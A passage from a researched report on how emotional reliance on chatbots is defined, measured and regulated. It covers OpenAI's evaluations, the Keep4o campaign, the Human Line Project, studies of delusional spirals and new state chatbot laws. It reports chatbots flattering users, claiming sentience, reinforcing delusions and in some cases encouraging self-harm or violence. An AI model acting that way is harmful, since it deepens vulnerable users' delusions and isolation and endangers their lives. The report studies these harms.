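The conservative definition required an identifiable real person explicitly seeking help with a psychological problem. The expansive one required only that mental health be at least a minor topic. A novelist asking for help with a depressed character would presumably meet only the expansive definition. A language model classified 1,317 conversations (0.21 percent) as meeting the conservative definition and 30,394 (4.9 percent) as meeting the expansive one, 23 times as many.

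McBain and colleagues suggest that differences like this help explain why published estimates vary so widely. OpenAI reported possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.01 percent of messages, while the nonprofit Common Sense Media reported that 72 percent of teenagers had used chatbots as companions. The gap is also partly due to units, since OpenAI's figure is a share of messages and Common Sense Media's is a share of teenagers. OpenAI's figure for psychosis or mania is seven times higher when measured as a share of weekly users.

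The study's labels are also uncertain. Two researchers independently judged 370 of the conversations and agreed on 94 percent of them. But most conversations plainly had nothing to do with mental health, so the two would often have agreed by chance. Kappa, a statistic that corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.65. By the researchers' final labels, a third of the conversations the language model flagged were not about mental health.

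OpenAI's announcement does not correct its clinicians' 71 to 77 percent agreement for chance. If each clinician had called half of the replies undesirable, chance alone would have produced 50 percent agreement, and kappa would be between 0.42 and 0.54. With a more lopsided split, kappa would be lower.

McBain and colleagues recommend reporting three tiers of conversations separately: crisis or high-risk, clinically framed, and broader emotional or interpersonal. They want reliable detection and escalation for the first tier and accurate advice and referral for the second. They place emotional dependence in the third, which is the least medical tier and the one where clinicians have the weakest claim to decide alone. The researchers wrote both definitions and judged the conversations themselves. Because the data were anonymous, they could not ask users whether they had been looking for help.

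### Later tests and their simulated users

OpenAI has since changed its tests more than its definition. When it released GPT-5.1, OpenAI described the emotional reliance test as covering "output related to unhealthy emotional dependence or attachment to ChatGPT", nearly the same words as in October 2025. The test has the advantage of assessing the model's output rather than the user. A company can forbid its chatbot to discourage someone from seeing friends without first deciding whether that person is ill, though somebody still has to decide which attachments are unhealthy.

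By July 2026 the company was testing whole conversations. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) explains that a simulated user talks to the model, the conversation develops according to the model's replies, and every reply counts toward the score. This is a better test of attachment, which usually grows over many exchanges. The scores did not rise steadily from one model to the next:

| Model | Replies that complied with the emotional reliance policy |
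|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 85.7 percent |
| GPT-5.2 | 95.3 percent |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.5 percent |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5 percent |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.3 percent |

OpenAI's voice models did worse. On a separate test of spoken conversations, OpenAI reports that GPT-Live-1 scored 82 percent and the existing voice model scored 88 percent, even though OpenAI had built the test around the existing model's weaknesses.

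OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports an improvement on GPT-5.6 Sol and describes a lower threshold for teenagers. With users it knows or predicts to be under 18, the model should not take part in romantic roleplay or offer itself as a substitute for real relationships. With users of any age, it should not encourage "exclusive or dependency-forming relationships". Age is a reasonable basis for a stricter rule for teenagers, but the rule still raises the question of who speaks for them.

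In describing these tests, OpenAI does not mention affected users helping to write the simulated conversations or set the thresholds. The simulations are deliberately adversarial, so they may expose bad replies well. But a simulated user cannot report afterwards that a reply felt like a rejection even though it passed the test.

### Advisers without a veto

Two weeks before it published the reliance figures, OpenAI introduced a council to "help define what healthy interactions with AI should look like". Becker's Behavioral Health's *OpenAI forms AI, well-being council* reports that it had eight members. OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) describes members by their degrees, positions and research. They include David Mohr, who studies how technology can treat depression and anxiety, and Munmun De Choudhury, who studies online technologies and mental health. The profiles of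 these two and four others do not mention personal experience of mental illness or of attachment to a chatbot. Some members may, like Patricia Deegan, have such experience, but OpenAI did not present it as a qualification.

Individual members of the council helped OpenAI decide which parental controls to build first and how to tell parents that a teenager might be in distress. But the company says it remains responsible for its own decisions, which puts the council on the placation rung of Arnstein's ladder.

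A dispute over erotic conversations tested this arrangement. In October 2025, hours after OpenAI introduced the council, its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced an "adult mode" for ChatGPT. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that council members unanimously opposed the plan in January 2026, after the company had told them it would go ahead. They argued that it could foster unhealthy emotional dependence and that minors would get around the controls.

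OpenAI postponed the feature in early March and shelved it later that month. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) attributes the retreat to pushback from all three groups, so it is unclear how much the council's vote contributed. Even the professionals OpenAI chose could not block a decision about dependence. Someone with lived experience would bring different knowledge to the council but have no more power.

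OpenAI has also partnered with the American Psychological Association, with a focus on young people. In OpenAI's announcement, the association's chief executive, Arthur Evans, says it contributes developmental science and clinical expertise, so this partnership also brings in professionals.

Another laboratory, xAI, has made closeness to a chatbot a selling point. Fortune (2025) reports that xAI introduced a "companion mode" for its chatbot Grok, with characters that include a highly sexualized anime persona called Ani. xAI may still guard against dependence by limiting how these companions behave. But a user who tells Ani that they prefer her to real people is using the product much as xAI designed it, while OpenAI's example treats the same remark as a reason to mention other people. Anthropic has approached such problems through a broader concept, disempowerment. Without a shared definition,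 one company can treat a user's attachment as a warning sign while another designs its product to encourage it.

### Should clinicians write the definition?

The best argument for relying on clinicians is that some users are in immediate danger. OpenAI estimates that 0.15 percent of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. A company that knows this has a duty to act quickly, and clinicians are trained to judge urgent risk. The federal definition of recovery came out nearly six years after the Austin meeting on recovery, whereas OpenAI's clinicians did their work over a few months.

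People in a crisis may also be unable to say which reply would help. In another of OpenAI's examples, a terrified user believes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts. ChatGPT replies that no aircraft can do this, suggests ways to calm down and offers a crisis number. Nobody should have to negotiate the wording of that reply during a crisis. But people can contribute their views afterwards, and sometimes sooner. The London researchers who developed VOICE tested it on psychiatric inpatients, most of them diagnosed with active psychosis.

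The argument from danger is much weaker for emotional reliance. Attachment usually develops over weeks or months, which leaves time to ask people about it. They know what they were doing before they started using the chatbot, whom they have stopped seeing and whether they miss those people. Clinicians also have a selection problem, like the one in surveys of antidepressant forums, because they tend to meet people whose chatbot use has gone badly. Those who are happy with it have little reason to seek treatment.

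OpenAI's commercial interests are another reason to involve outsiders it did not choose. The company gains when people use ChatGPT more, and it also faces lawsuits when that use ends badly. Platformer doubts that all AI companies will keep treating emotional dependence as a problem, because some may come to see it as proof that their product works. Clinicians the company invites to advise it can object to this, but they cannot overrule the company, as the dispute over adult mode showed.

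Letting current users set the definition would create a different bias. People who are deeply attached to a chatbot may defend the attachment, and people the chatbot harmed may have stopped using it. OpenAI would need to hear from both, and from people like Ruth, whom it might flag by mistake. It already sends its definitions to outside reviewers in the third of its five steps. It could send the reliance taxonomy to all three groups then, and keep its emergency rules in force while they read it.

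## The Keep4o users who reject the label of unhealthy reliance

Some people whom OpenAI might count as emotionally reliant have organized against that description. They campaigned under the hashtag #keep4o to save GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model from May 2024 to August 2025. They say OpenAI harmed them by taking the model away, and that their attachment to it was not a disorder.

### Removal, rerouting and retirement

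On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Thousands of users protested within hours, and within days Sam Altman restored the model for paying subscribers. In a post that the software developer Willison (2025) reproduced, Altman promised "plenty of notice" before any later retirement. Daring Fireball's *OpenAI Brings Back Legacy ChatGPT 4o Model in Response to Outcry* (2025) quotes another post, in which Altman called the sudden removal "a mistake", but he was referring to models that people "depended on in their workflows", not models they had treated as companions.

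In September, OpenAI began overriding some users' choice of model. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) had announced that, whichever model the user had selected, conversations with signs of "acute distress" would soon go to a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. By the end of the month, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, described the trigger more broadly as "sensitive and emotional topics". The Decoder reports that ChatGPT could switch models for a single message and told users only if they asked. Users could not turn the switching off. One user quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* complained of "silent overrides" and said that adults deserved to choose for themselves.

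On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It had promised users "plenty of notice" and gave them fifteen days. The company said it had used feedback from GPT-4o's supporters to make newer models warmer and easier to customize, and that only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, estimates that this was about 100,000 people. If OpenAI's figure included free users, who could not select GPT-4o, the share was higher among those who could. The announcement did not present the retirement as a safety measure.

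According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, businesses kept access to GPT-4o in their customized chatbots until 3 April, and software developers could still reach it through the API, OpenAI's interface for other programs. The Keep4o campaign was still active in October. 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), from a Chinese technology outlet, describes a supporter's proposal that OpenAI publish the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so that others could run it. The supporter compared this to keeping a cooked dish without asking for the recipe.

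### What the campaigners asked for

The largest study of the campaign is *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* by Wu (2026), an independent researcher. Wu collected 61,846 public posts with the hashtag from X, excluding replies and reposts. In total, 6,270 accounts published these posts in 38 languages between August 2025 and March 2026.

Wu wrote definitions for each category, revised them in several rounds of trial coding, and had the language model GPT-4o mini apply them to every post. The model first set aside 4,427 posts that made no sense on their own. For each remaining post, it recorded the main theme, any reason for keeping GPT-4o, and any claim, meaning a demand or an objection. For example, a post that asked OpenAI to keep GPT-4o and added that caring about it was "not an obsession" contained two claims, while a post that only asked people to share a petition contained none.

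The model found at least one explicit claim in 27,560 posts, or 48 percent of those it could code. The main claims were as follows:

| Claim | Posts | Share of posts with a claim |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI should explain its decisions and answer for them | 12,748 | 46 percent |
| OpenAI should restore or keep access to GPT-4o | 11,613 | 42 percent |
| OpenAI should stop or undo changes to how models behave, including rerouting | 5,746 | 21 percent |
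| Users should be able to choose a model and refuse changes | 5,463 | 20 percent |
| People should stop stigmatizing users and their relationships with AI | 3,563 | 13 percent |
| Users or AI systems have broader rights that deserve respect | 3,371 | 12 percent |
| Users should get fair notice and an adequate replacement | 3,203 | 12 percent |
| OpenAI should preserve the model for the long term | 976 | 4 percent |
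| OpenAI should pay compensation or offer another remedy | 311 | 1 percent |

The shares add up to more than 100 percent because one post could make as many as three claims. Campaigners asked OpenAI to account for its actions about as often as they asked for the model back, and almost nobody asked for money.

The 13 percent figure for stigma includes posts that objected to portrayals of users as addicted or delusional, and posts that objected to critics dismissing campaigners as spam or fake accounts. The share that rejected a psychiatric label may therefore be smaller. The whole category is only about 6 percent of the posts the model could code.

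People who used the hashtag had already taken a side. Users whom GPT-4o had harmed, or who were glad to see it go, had little reason to use it. The percentages are also shares of posts rather than people, and the average account wrote about ten posts.

Wu has so far checked the coding of the reasons, in a sample of 200 posts, but not yet the coding of the claims. One human coder's agreement with the majority of five language models gave kappas between 0.52 and 0.80 for the six main categories of reasons. The small gap between 46 and 42 percent could therefore be a product of the coding, though the much larger gap between accountability and stigma is harder to explain that way.

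In an earlier study, *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) examined 1,482 English-language posts from 381 accounts, all from 6 to 14 August 2025. Two researchers read and coded every post. About 27 percent of the posts expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, 13 percent described depending on it for practical purposes such as work, and 6 percent did both. One person had relied on it as a partner in a creative business. Another had named it Rui and wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Moving to a competitor's chatbot could not help someone who saw the companion that way, which may be why so many protested instead of leaving.

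Lai also tested whether the loss of choice turned complaints into claims about rights. Among posts that mentioned losing a choice, 28 percent used the language of rights, compared with 15 percent of other posts. The two groups did not clearly differ in their use of language about grief and friendship. About half of the 31 posts with the strongest wording, such as "forced", claimed a right. That sample is very small, and Lai detected these themes with word lists that missed many cases. Still, the results suggest that some users missed a companion and also resented being overruled.

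### Loss as the injury

OpenAI defines emotional reliance by the harm attachment does to the rest of a person's life. The Keep4o users see harm in what the company did when it abruptly removed a model, rerouted private conversations and treated the people who objected as unwell.

Daring Fireball quoted a user who said losing the model "feels like someone died". *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) quotes a Japanese user who "cried all morning". Stephanie Johnson, a clinical psychologist, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that some users might grieve as they would for a close friend, and called their experience "the loss of a relationship".

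Rerouting can hurt someone whose use is healthy by OpenAI's own standard. Suppose Ruth chose GPT-4o for her evening conversations about her voices. One night she mentions a frightening voice, and a different model answers in a different tone. OpenAI would regard this as extra care, but Ruth might feel she had been passed to a stranger for being honest, and she might stop mentioning the voices.

The users object to stigmatizing remarks from OpenAI's staff as well as from outsiders. Wu reports that a member of the company's technical staff called GPT-4o "insufficiently aligned" and wrote "I hope it dies soon" in a post that was later deleted.

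Both definitions of harm can apply to the same person. Daniel, who stopped answering his friends' calls, may have been worse off because of his attachment to ChatGPT. If OpenAI then withdrew the model he talked to, he would have nobody left to call and would be worse off again.

The dispute over antidepressants offers a way to separate the two questions. Withdrawal symptoms do not show whether a drug was good for someone, but they are a reason to stop it gradually. Retiring a chatbot gradually might mean giving users several months' notice, keeping both models available for a time, and letting users save their past conversations. OpenAI could do all of this without deciding whether anyone's attachment was healthy.

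### Refusing the label

In a post quoted by 量子位, a Keep4o supporter wrote that the campaign, after all these months, was not stubbornness, delusion or illness. Psychiatric survivors had made a similar objection when they protested against other people defining their experience and insisted that anger at the mental health system was not a symptom.

The label "delusional" fits many of these users poorly. *My Boyfriend is AI* (Pataranutaporn, Karny and colleagues, 2025) studied a Reddit forum for people with AI companions. One member wrote, "I know he's not 'real' but I still love him", and denied that the relationship was "unhealthy". This person did not mistake software for a human being. It is unclear how many members believe their companion is conscious, because the forum bans discussing it.

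The label "dependent" is harder to reject, and some members accept it. Pataranutaporn and colleagues used a language model to classify 1,506 of the forum's top-ranked posts. It classified 9.5 percent as acknowledging emotional dependency, 3.0 percent as describing net harm, and 25.4 percent as describing a clear net benefit. At least two-thirds of the posts that acknowledged dependency therefore did not describe net harm. In 4.3 percent, the writer avoided real relationships, which comes closest to OpenAI's criterion. These figures probably understate the harm, because they come from popular posts in a supportive forum. Agreement with a second language model's classifications was only moderate.

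Survivors and Keep4o users are not comparable in what they wanted. Survivors opposed a service that courts could force on them, while Keep4o users defend a product and want the company to keep supplying it. Keep4o users can close their accounts, and nobody can detain them for refusing GPT-5. Rerouting resembles compulsion in one respect, since a system assesses what someone has said and overrides their choice of model, but it is far milder than forced treatment.

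A closer parallel is the patient who supported the Royal College of Psychiatrists' appeal against restrictions on electroconvulsive therapy, a treatment that other patients had described as an injury. The case of GPT-4o is more complicated because the product may have shaped its users' wish to keep it.

### Attachment as evidence of harm

Critics of the campaign argue that the attachment is itself the problem. GPT-4o had a reputation for sycophancy, and in April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made the model flatter people even more. On this view, people who have been flattered for months will want to keep the model, so their protests are a sign of the damage. Daring Fireball, a technology blog, wrote of the grieving users, "These people need help". According to TechRadar's *Sam Altman is ‘uneasy’ about the way people use ChatGPT*, Altman said OpenAI did not want its AI to reinforce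 the beliefs of people "prone to delusion".

Separate evidence suggests that some users came to serious harm. The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much* reports that a victim-support group, the Human Line Project, has gathered about 300 cases of chatbot-related delusions, most involving GPT-4o. Sources' *OpenAI’s 4o Valentine’s breakup* mentions 13 consolidated lawsuits alleging that the model isolated people, reinforced their delusions or encouraged suicide.

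These cases are a good reason to investigate GPT-4o, but they cannot show that attachment to it is usually harmful. GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, so it would appear in many cases even if it were no more dangerous than other models. The argument also becomes circular if fondness for GPT-4o counts as a symptom, because no satisfied user could give evidence in its favor. Former patients faced the same problem when professionals treated their complaints as part of their illness. To avoid this circularity, critics need evidence of harm other than the attachment itself, such as lost friendships or neglected work.

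Some users offer evidence of the opposite. One member of the Reddit forum, who has borderline personality disorder, said that talking to people was exhausting because they constantly looked for signs of rejection. They found talking to an AI companion called Solin restful, and said it left them more energy for talking to human friends. If that is accurate, the attachment supported this person's relationships instead of replacing them. Johnson also thought that some socially excluded or neurodivergent people could benefit from practicing social skills with a friendly chatbot.

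People also gave reasons other than attachment for wanting the model. Of the 22,879 posts that Wu coded as giving a reason, 37 percent appealed to trust or an emotional bond, 31 percent to GPT-4o's style and the quality of its replies, and 29 percent to users' rights. Fidji Simo, OpenAI's head of applications, described emotional attachment to AI as inevitable. If she is right, attachment alone cannot show that someone is unwell, and a company that expects attachment should plan for what happens when it withdraws a model.

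A weakness of the users' reply is that someone whose delusion GPT-4o confirmed might also say that it was the only one who understood them. Feeling understood is good evidence of what a conversation was like, but it cannot show whether the model failed to detect a danger.

### What changed in later models

Many campaigners said that the newer models had lost GPT-4o's empathy. Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, tested this with 14 scripted conversations about subjects such as grief, loneliness, panic attacks and self-harm. A clinical psychologist wrote the user's side, which stayed the same for every model. Each of three OpenAI models went through each ten-turn conversation five times, giving 2,100 replies in all. An automated system then scored every reply from 1 to 10 on six qualities, of which three matter most here:

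| Quality | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| Recognizing a crisis | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Avoiding unsafe advice | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |

The differences in empathy could easily be due to chance, but the differences in recognizing crises and avoiding unsafe advice are very unlikely to be. The newer models recognized crises more reliably but were somewhat more likely to give advice they should have left to a professional. In a conversation where a 17-year-old disclosed self-harm, GPT-4o's average score for recognizing the crisis fell to 3.6 on the second and third turns, while GPT-5-mini's never fell below 7.8. In the conversation about panic attacks, GPT-4o scored 9.68 for avoiding unsafe advice and GPT-5-mini scored 7.64.

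This does not prove the campaigners were mistaken. o4-mini and GPT-5-mini are smaller models, not the flagships that replaced GPT-4o for paying subscribers. The first author's company makes the scoring system, and no human experts checked its scores. Most empathy scores were also close to the maximum, which left little room for a difference to appear.

The scoring system may also have measured something different from what users mean by "empathy". It scored replies for recognizing and validating a person's feelings. Campaigners also missed GPT-4o's humor, its conversational rhythm and the history they shared with it, which a scripted conversation with a new user cannot reproduce. Keeman and Keeman suggest that GPT-4o's replies varied more, so people remembered the best ones. But o4-mini's empathy scores varied even more, and since no users rated the replies, this explanation remains a guess.

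In a fairer test, former GPT-4o users would help write the questions, as psychiatric inpatients did for VOICE, and rate replies without knowing which model produced them. Clinicians could still separately score how each model handled a crisis. If users preferred GPT-4o's replies while clinicians found that it missed more emergencies, both groups would be right about what they had judged, and OpenAI would know better which qualities to keep.

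## Harmed users, bereaved families and the new chatbot laws

The Keep4o campaigners wanted a chatbot back, but other users say a chatbot injured them. These users have organized with relatives of people who lost touch with reality or died. Legislators can therefore hear from two groups whose accounts of the harm often differ.

### The Human Line Project

In March 2025 a relative of Etienne Brisson, a 25-year-old business coach in Quebec, told his family that he had developed a sentient AI capable of love. Patriquin (2025), in *Meet the Quebecer leading the human resistance against AI*, reports that the man seemed not to have eaten or slept for days when police took him to a psychiatric hospital. "They've locked me in for 21 days," he wrote to the chatbot, which replied that it would never leave him. Brisson then sent questionnaires to more than 100 people who had posted about similar experiences,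 mostly on Reddit. Six of the ten who replied in the first week described hospitalizations or deaths.

Brisson founded the Human Line Project that month. It collects reports of harm, runs a peer support group, and connects people with lawyers, journalists and researchers. Brisson and a colleague funded it with $65,000 of their savings. It aims to make AI companies change how their chatbots interact with people, which Brisson expects to happen first through the courts and then through regulation.

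The support group began with four people. The Hustle's 2026 profile, *Meet the guys you call when AI breaks your brain*, counts about 400 members, about 20 of whom attend meetings each week. Members call people who have had delusions "spiralers" and the others "friends and family". Dupré explains in *Meet the Group Breaking People Out of AI Delusions* why the group gave friends and family their own channel. Many people who have just come out of a spiral find it helpful to go over their beliefs in detail, but this can be very painful for someone whose marriage is ending because of similar beliefs. Both groups can still join a weekly video call.

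Early American ex-patient groups excluded people who had not been patients, for fear of being led by them. A relative of a harmed user founded the Human Line Project, but its first employee, Allan Brooks, who now oversees the moderators, was a harmed user himself. Brooks, a corporate recruiter in Ontario, spent weeks in 2025 believing that he and ChatGPT had discovered a dangerous new mathematics.

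Moderators interview applicants by video before admitting them. They started doing this after people who were still deep in a delusion joined and posted long, often AI-written arguments that their discoveries were real. Screening probably makes the group safer, but it also keeps out people who deny that they were harmed. Brooks told Dupré that he hears from as many people who insist they were never delusional as from people who want help.

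### "Spirals" and getting better

Members usually say "spiral" rather than "psychosis". Some compare getting out of one to leaving a cult, and Brisson compares the experience to an abusive relationship. Both comparisons imply that something outside the person is to blame, whereas a diagnosis describes what is wrong with the person. Brisson wants members to see that they are "not crazy", which he says reduces their shame. But the phrase may suggest that other people with psychosis are crazy, a stigma former psychiatric patients spent decades fighting.

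The members also disagree with some people about what counts as a delusion. Mathematical claims can sometimes be proved wrong, but Brooks finds spiritual ones much harder to challenge because religion is already a matter of personal belief.

In NPR's *AI chatbots upended their lives. Now they're finding support from each other* (2026), members describe recovery as rebuilding relationships with people. "If this was a disease, the cure is human connection," Brooks said. Another moderator, James, values conversations in which people disagree with him and take time to answer, which ChatGPT never did. Like personal recovery, this view emphasizes a life with other people, but the group also expects members to stop believing what the chatbot told them.

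Brisson's relative shows why it can be hard to say who has recovered. He now says the chatbot caused his psychosis, and he is proud that his story inspired the project. He still uses ChatGPT occasionally, according to Patriquin, and The Hustle reports that he feels ashamed and has a lingering sense of emptiness. A clinician might say he has recovered because the delusion is gone. Other members might worry that he will relapse. The standard of personal recovery would leave that decision to him alone.

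### People who want to stop

Other users gather on r/ChatbotAddiction, a Reddit forum for people who struggle to control their chatbot use. In *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse*, Zhu, Coifman and Jin (2026) collected 2,428 posts from this forum and from r/AIDangers, which is mostly about wider risks such as human extinction. They used language models to assign each post one main theme. Their published breakdown covers 1,185 posts. Of these, 176 were mainly about addiction, dependency or displaced relationships, and 153 were about relapse, recovery and support. The breakdown combines the two forums, so it does not show how common these themes are among people trying to quit.

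One poster had exchanged almost 13,000 messages with the same chatbot. Others felt manipulated or "pushed away" when an update changed a companion's behavior, as Keep4o users did. Unlike Keep4o users, though, the posters wanted to stop using chatbots. They described deleting apps, exercising, seeing people and rebuilding daily routines, and some described relapses. Zhu and colleagues conclude that recovery in these posts meant regaining control, and that users often resisted being treated as irrational even while describing their distress.

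Unlike many patients on antidepressants, these users chose the word "addiction" themselves. The word covers whether people can stop when they want to, which OpenAI's definition of emotional reliance leaves out. Daniel, who no longer answers his friends' calls, might meet OpenAI's standard without ever having tried to quit. Someone who keeps up with work and friends but has failed to quit five times might not meet it, even though that person, unlike Daniel, has asked for help.

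### What 19 people's chat logs contained

Members of the Human Line Project also supplied much of the evidence for the most detailed study of these conversations. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 391,562 messages from 19 people. Some responded to a survey that ran from September 2025 to January 2026 and uploaded their logs. Others gave their logs to the Human Line Project, which removed identifying details and passed the logs on with the participants' consent. The researchers excluded logs that showed no evidence of delusions, so the study cannot show how often long chatbot use leads to them. One person's log made up almost a third of all the messages, while another contained only 125.

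Five researchers first read samples of the logs and listed features that seemed important. The team then reduced 53 possible codes to 28, with guidance from a psychiatrist. They drew partly on diagnostic manuals and on the Positive and Negative Syndrome Scale, which clinicians also use to judge remission in schizophrenia. Each code describes one feature of a message, such as a user expressing suicidal thoughts or a chatbot claiming to have feelings. The team then used a language model to check every message against the codes.

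| Feature | How often the model found it |
|---|---|
| Some form of sycophancy | More than 70 percent of chatbot messages |
| The chatbot attributed great significance to the user or their ideas | 37.5 percent of chatbot messages |
| The chatbot presented itself as sentient | 21.2 percent of chatbot messages |
| The user showed delusional thinking | 15.5 percent of user messages |

Some of these rates are probably too high. In a check of 280 randomly chosen messages, the model found 49 matches with the codes and the human raters found 25.

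The figures on suicide and violence are more reliable, because two researchers read every user message that the model had flagged. They confirmed that 69 messages expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help in 56 percent of these cases, and encouraged or enabled self-harm in 10 percent. It discouraged violence after only 17 percent of the 82 messages about violence toward others. The paper gives inconsistent figures for how often the chatbot encouraged violence, most often a third. One of the 19 people died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

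Conversations also lasted more than twice as long after a message that expressed romantic interest, whether the user or the chatbot had sent it. Such messages may keep people talking, or people who are already absorbed may be more likely to send them. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that the study cannot distinguish between these explanations, but still recommend that general-purpose chatbots not express romantic or platonic attachment to users. Under that rule, many Keep4o users would lose what they valued most.

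The participants gave the researchers their conversations and could describe what had happened to them, but the paper does not mention them helping to choose or review the codes. They might have questioned some of the codes, such as "reflective summary", a type of sycophancy in which the chatbot restates what the user has said. It appeared in 36 percent of chatbot messages. Therapists do the same thing to show that they are listening, so the participants could have said which summaries felt like listening and which felt like flattery. They might also have asked for a code for whatever helped them begin to doubt the chatbot, which none of the 28 covers.

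*DelusionEval* (2026) uses 16 of the codes in a safety test. It draws on real conversation histories from 18 users to check whether current chatbots still behave in these ways, and finds that they do. The real histories make the test more realistic than one based on invented users. But as with OpenAI's tests, professionals decided what would count as a bad reply.

### How relatives' reports differ from users'

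The Human Line Project's questionnaires make it possible to compare what users and relatives notice. Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026), in *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, analyzed 95 reports from users and 90 from other people, mostly relatives and partners. Pairs of clinicians coded each report, and Brisson was one of the paper's authors. The largest differences, along with some others that matter here, were as follows:

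| Feature of the report | Users | Relatives and others |
|---|---|---|
| The user became isolated | 31 percent | 84 percent |
| The user lost insight into their condition | 22 percent | 60 percent |
| A relationship broke down | 19 percent | 48 percent |
| The user could not control their chatbot use | 21 percent | 4 percent |
| The chatbot encouraged harm | 21 percent | 1 percent |
| The user recovered | 8 percent | 0 percent |

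Relatives reported more about what happened outside the conversation, while users reported more about the chatbot's behavior and their own struggle to stop using it. This is to be expected, since a wife can see that her husband no longer comes to dinner but may never have read his messages. A law based only on relatives' reports might therefore deal mainly with isolation and too little with what chatbots say.

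The comparison is limited because the two groups described different people, and relatives may report only the worst cases. The questionnaires also differed. The one for relatives asked directly whether the person had become isolated, which probably explains part of the largest gap. Everyone who filled one in wanted to report harm, so the percentages do not apply to chatbot users in general.

The clinicians also found it hard to agree on who had recovered, with a kappa of 0.35, compared with 0.74 for whether the person had been admitted to hospital. The brief written reports may not have contained enough detail to judge recovery, but researchers could have used a questionnaire to ask users about it directly.

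### From lawsuits to hearings

Families had gone to court before the Human Line Project existed. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in 2024 after months of conversations with chatbots on the platform Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company. In May 2025 a federal judge allowed most of the case to proceed and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. In January 2026 Character.AI and its co-defendant Google agreed to settle this case and several others, which left no ruling on what a chatbot company owes its users.

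The publicity may have achieved more than the rulings. Moore and colleagues describe two changes in 2025 as responses to cases like Setzer's. OpenAI announced better handling of users in crisis, and Character.AI ended open-ended roleplay for users under 18. In December, 42 state attorneys general demanded that companies protect people from "sycophantic and delusional outputs".

Adult users have also sued. Brisson introduced Brooks to Meetali Jain, a lawyer in Garcia's case, whose organization helped file seven lawsuits against OpenAI in November 2025. As one of the plaintiffs, Brooks can describe his own injury and decide whether to settle, which gives him more power than someone a company merely consults. But he has to show that ChatGPT caused an injury the law recognizes, and the outcome may reveal little about attachment that does not lead to such an injury.

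Congress held five hearings in 2025 on chatbots and mental health, according to *DelusionEval*. At a Senate hearing on 16 September, the witnesses were three parents, a representative of Common Sense Media and a psychologist from the American Psychological Association. Two of the parents, Garcia and Matthew Raine, had each lost a son to suicide. The third, who testified anonymously, had a son who survived. At a House hearing on 18 November, two psychiatrists and a privacy researcher testified. Neither panel included a chatbot company or an adult who testified about being harmed or helped by their own chatbot use.

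Adults have also had some access to legislators through the Human Line Project, which, according to Dupré, has talked with lawmakers in the United States and Canada. But private conversations leave no public record of what adult users asked for, so nobody can later point out that a legislature ignored their requests.

### What the new laws define

In the United States, most of the new rules have come from the states. JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by a technology commission of the Virginia legislature, counts around 100 chatbot bills introduced in 2026, of which 16 became law. Most dealt with emotional and relational risks such as dependence, self-harm and delusional thinking.

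California and New York had acted in 2025. California's law, known as SB 243, was one that Garcia had publicly supported. In December 2025 China's internet regulator published draft rules for AI services that imitate human personality and interact with people emotionally. The three texts differ in what they cover and in how they treat dependence:

| Text | What it covers | Suicide and self-harm | Long or dependent use |
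|---|---|---|---|
| California, signed October 2025 | Chatbots capable of meeting a user's social needs and sustaining a relationship | The company must have a published protocol, including referrals to crisis services | Reminders to take a break at least every three hours, for users known to be minors |
| New York, in force November 2025 | AI designed to simulate a sustained human-like relationship | The company must have a protocol for detecting risk and referring users to crisis services | Reminders at least every three hours that the companion is not human, for all users |
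| China, draft of December 2025 | AI that imitates human personality and interacts emotionally | A person must take over the conversation and contact a guardian or emergency contact | The company must assess users' dependence and intervene in cases of addiction, with a reminder after two hours |

California and New York use a fixed period of time instead of defining dependence. Time is easy to measure but is a poor guide to whether someone is in trouble. Ruth might talk about her voices for three hours on a bad night and be fine, while Daniel might use a chatbot for twenty minutes at a time and gradually lose all his friends. The Chinese draft comes closer to the concern, but it leaves companies to judge who is dependent, and they would have to monitor users' emotions to do so.

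The definition of a companion chatbot also determines which companies have any duties. JCOTS defines one as AI "designed and marketed specifically" for emotional support or social interaction, but concludes that the category is not useful for policy because people also turn to general-purpose chatbots for companionship. The Human Line Project's reports support this conclusion, since ChatGPT was involved in 126 of the 185, compared with 15 for Character.AI and one for Replika, another companion service. Those numbers partly reflect ChatGPT's popularity, but a law limited to products sold as companions would miss most of these cases. California's definition is broader because it depends on what a chatbot can do, not on how a company markets it.

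Many of the new laws focus on children. JCOTS attributes this partly to a White House executive order that discouraged states from passing burdensome AI laws but exempted child safety laws. So a state that wanted to protect adults had a legal reason to start with minors, and parents were the obvious witnesses. But JCOTS found documented harm among adults and minors, and recommended measures against extreme harm for users of all ages.

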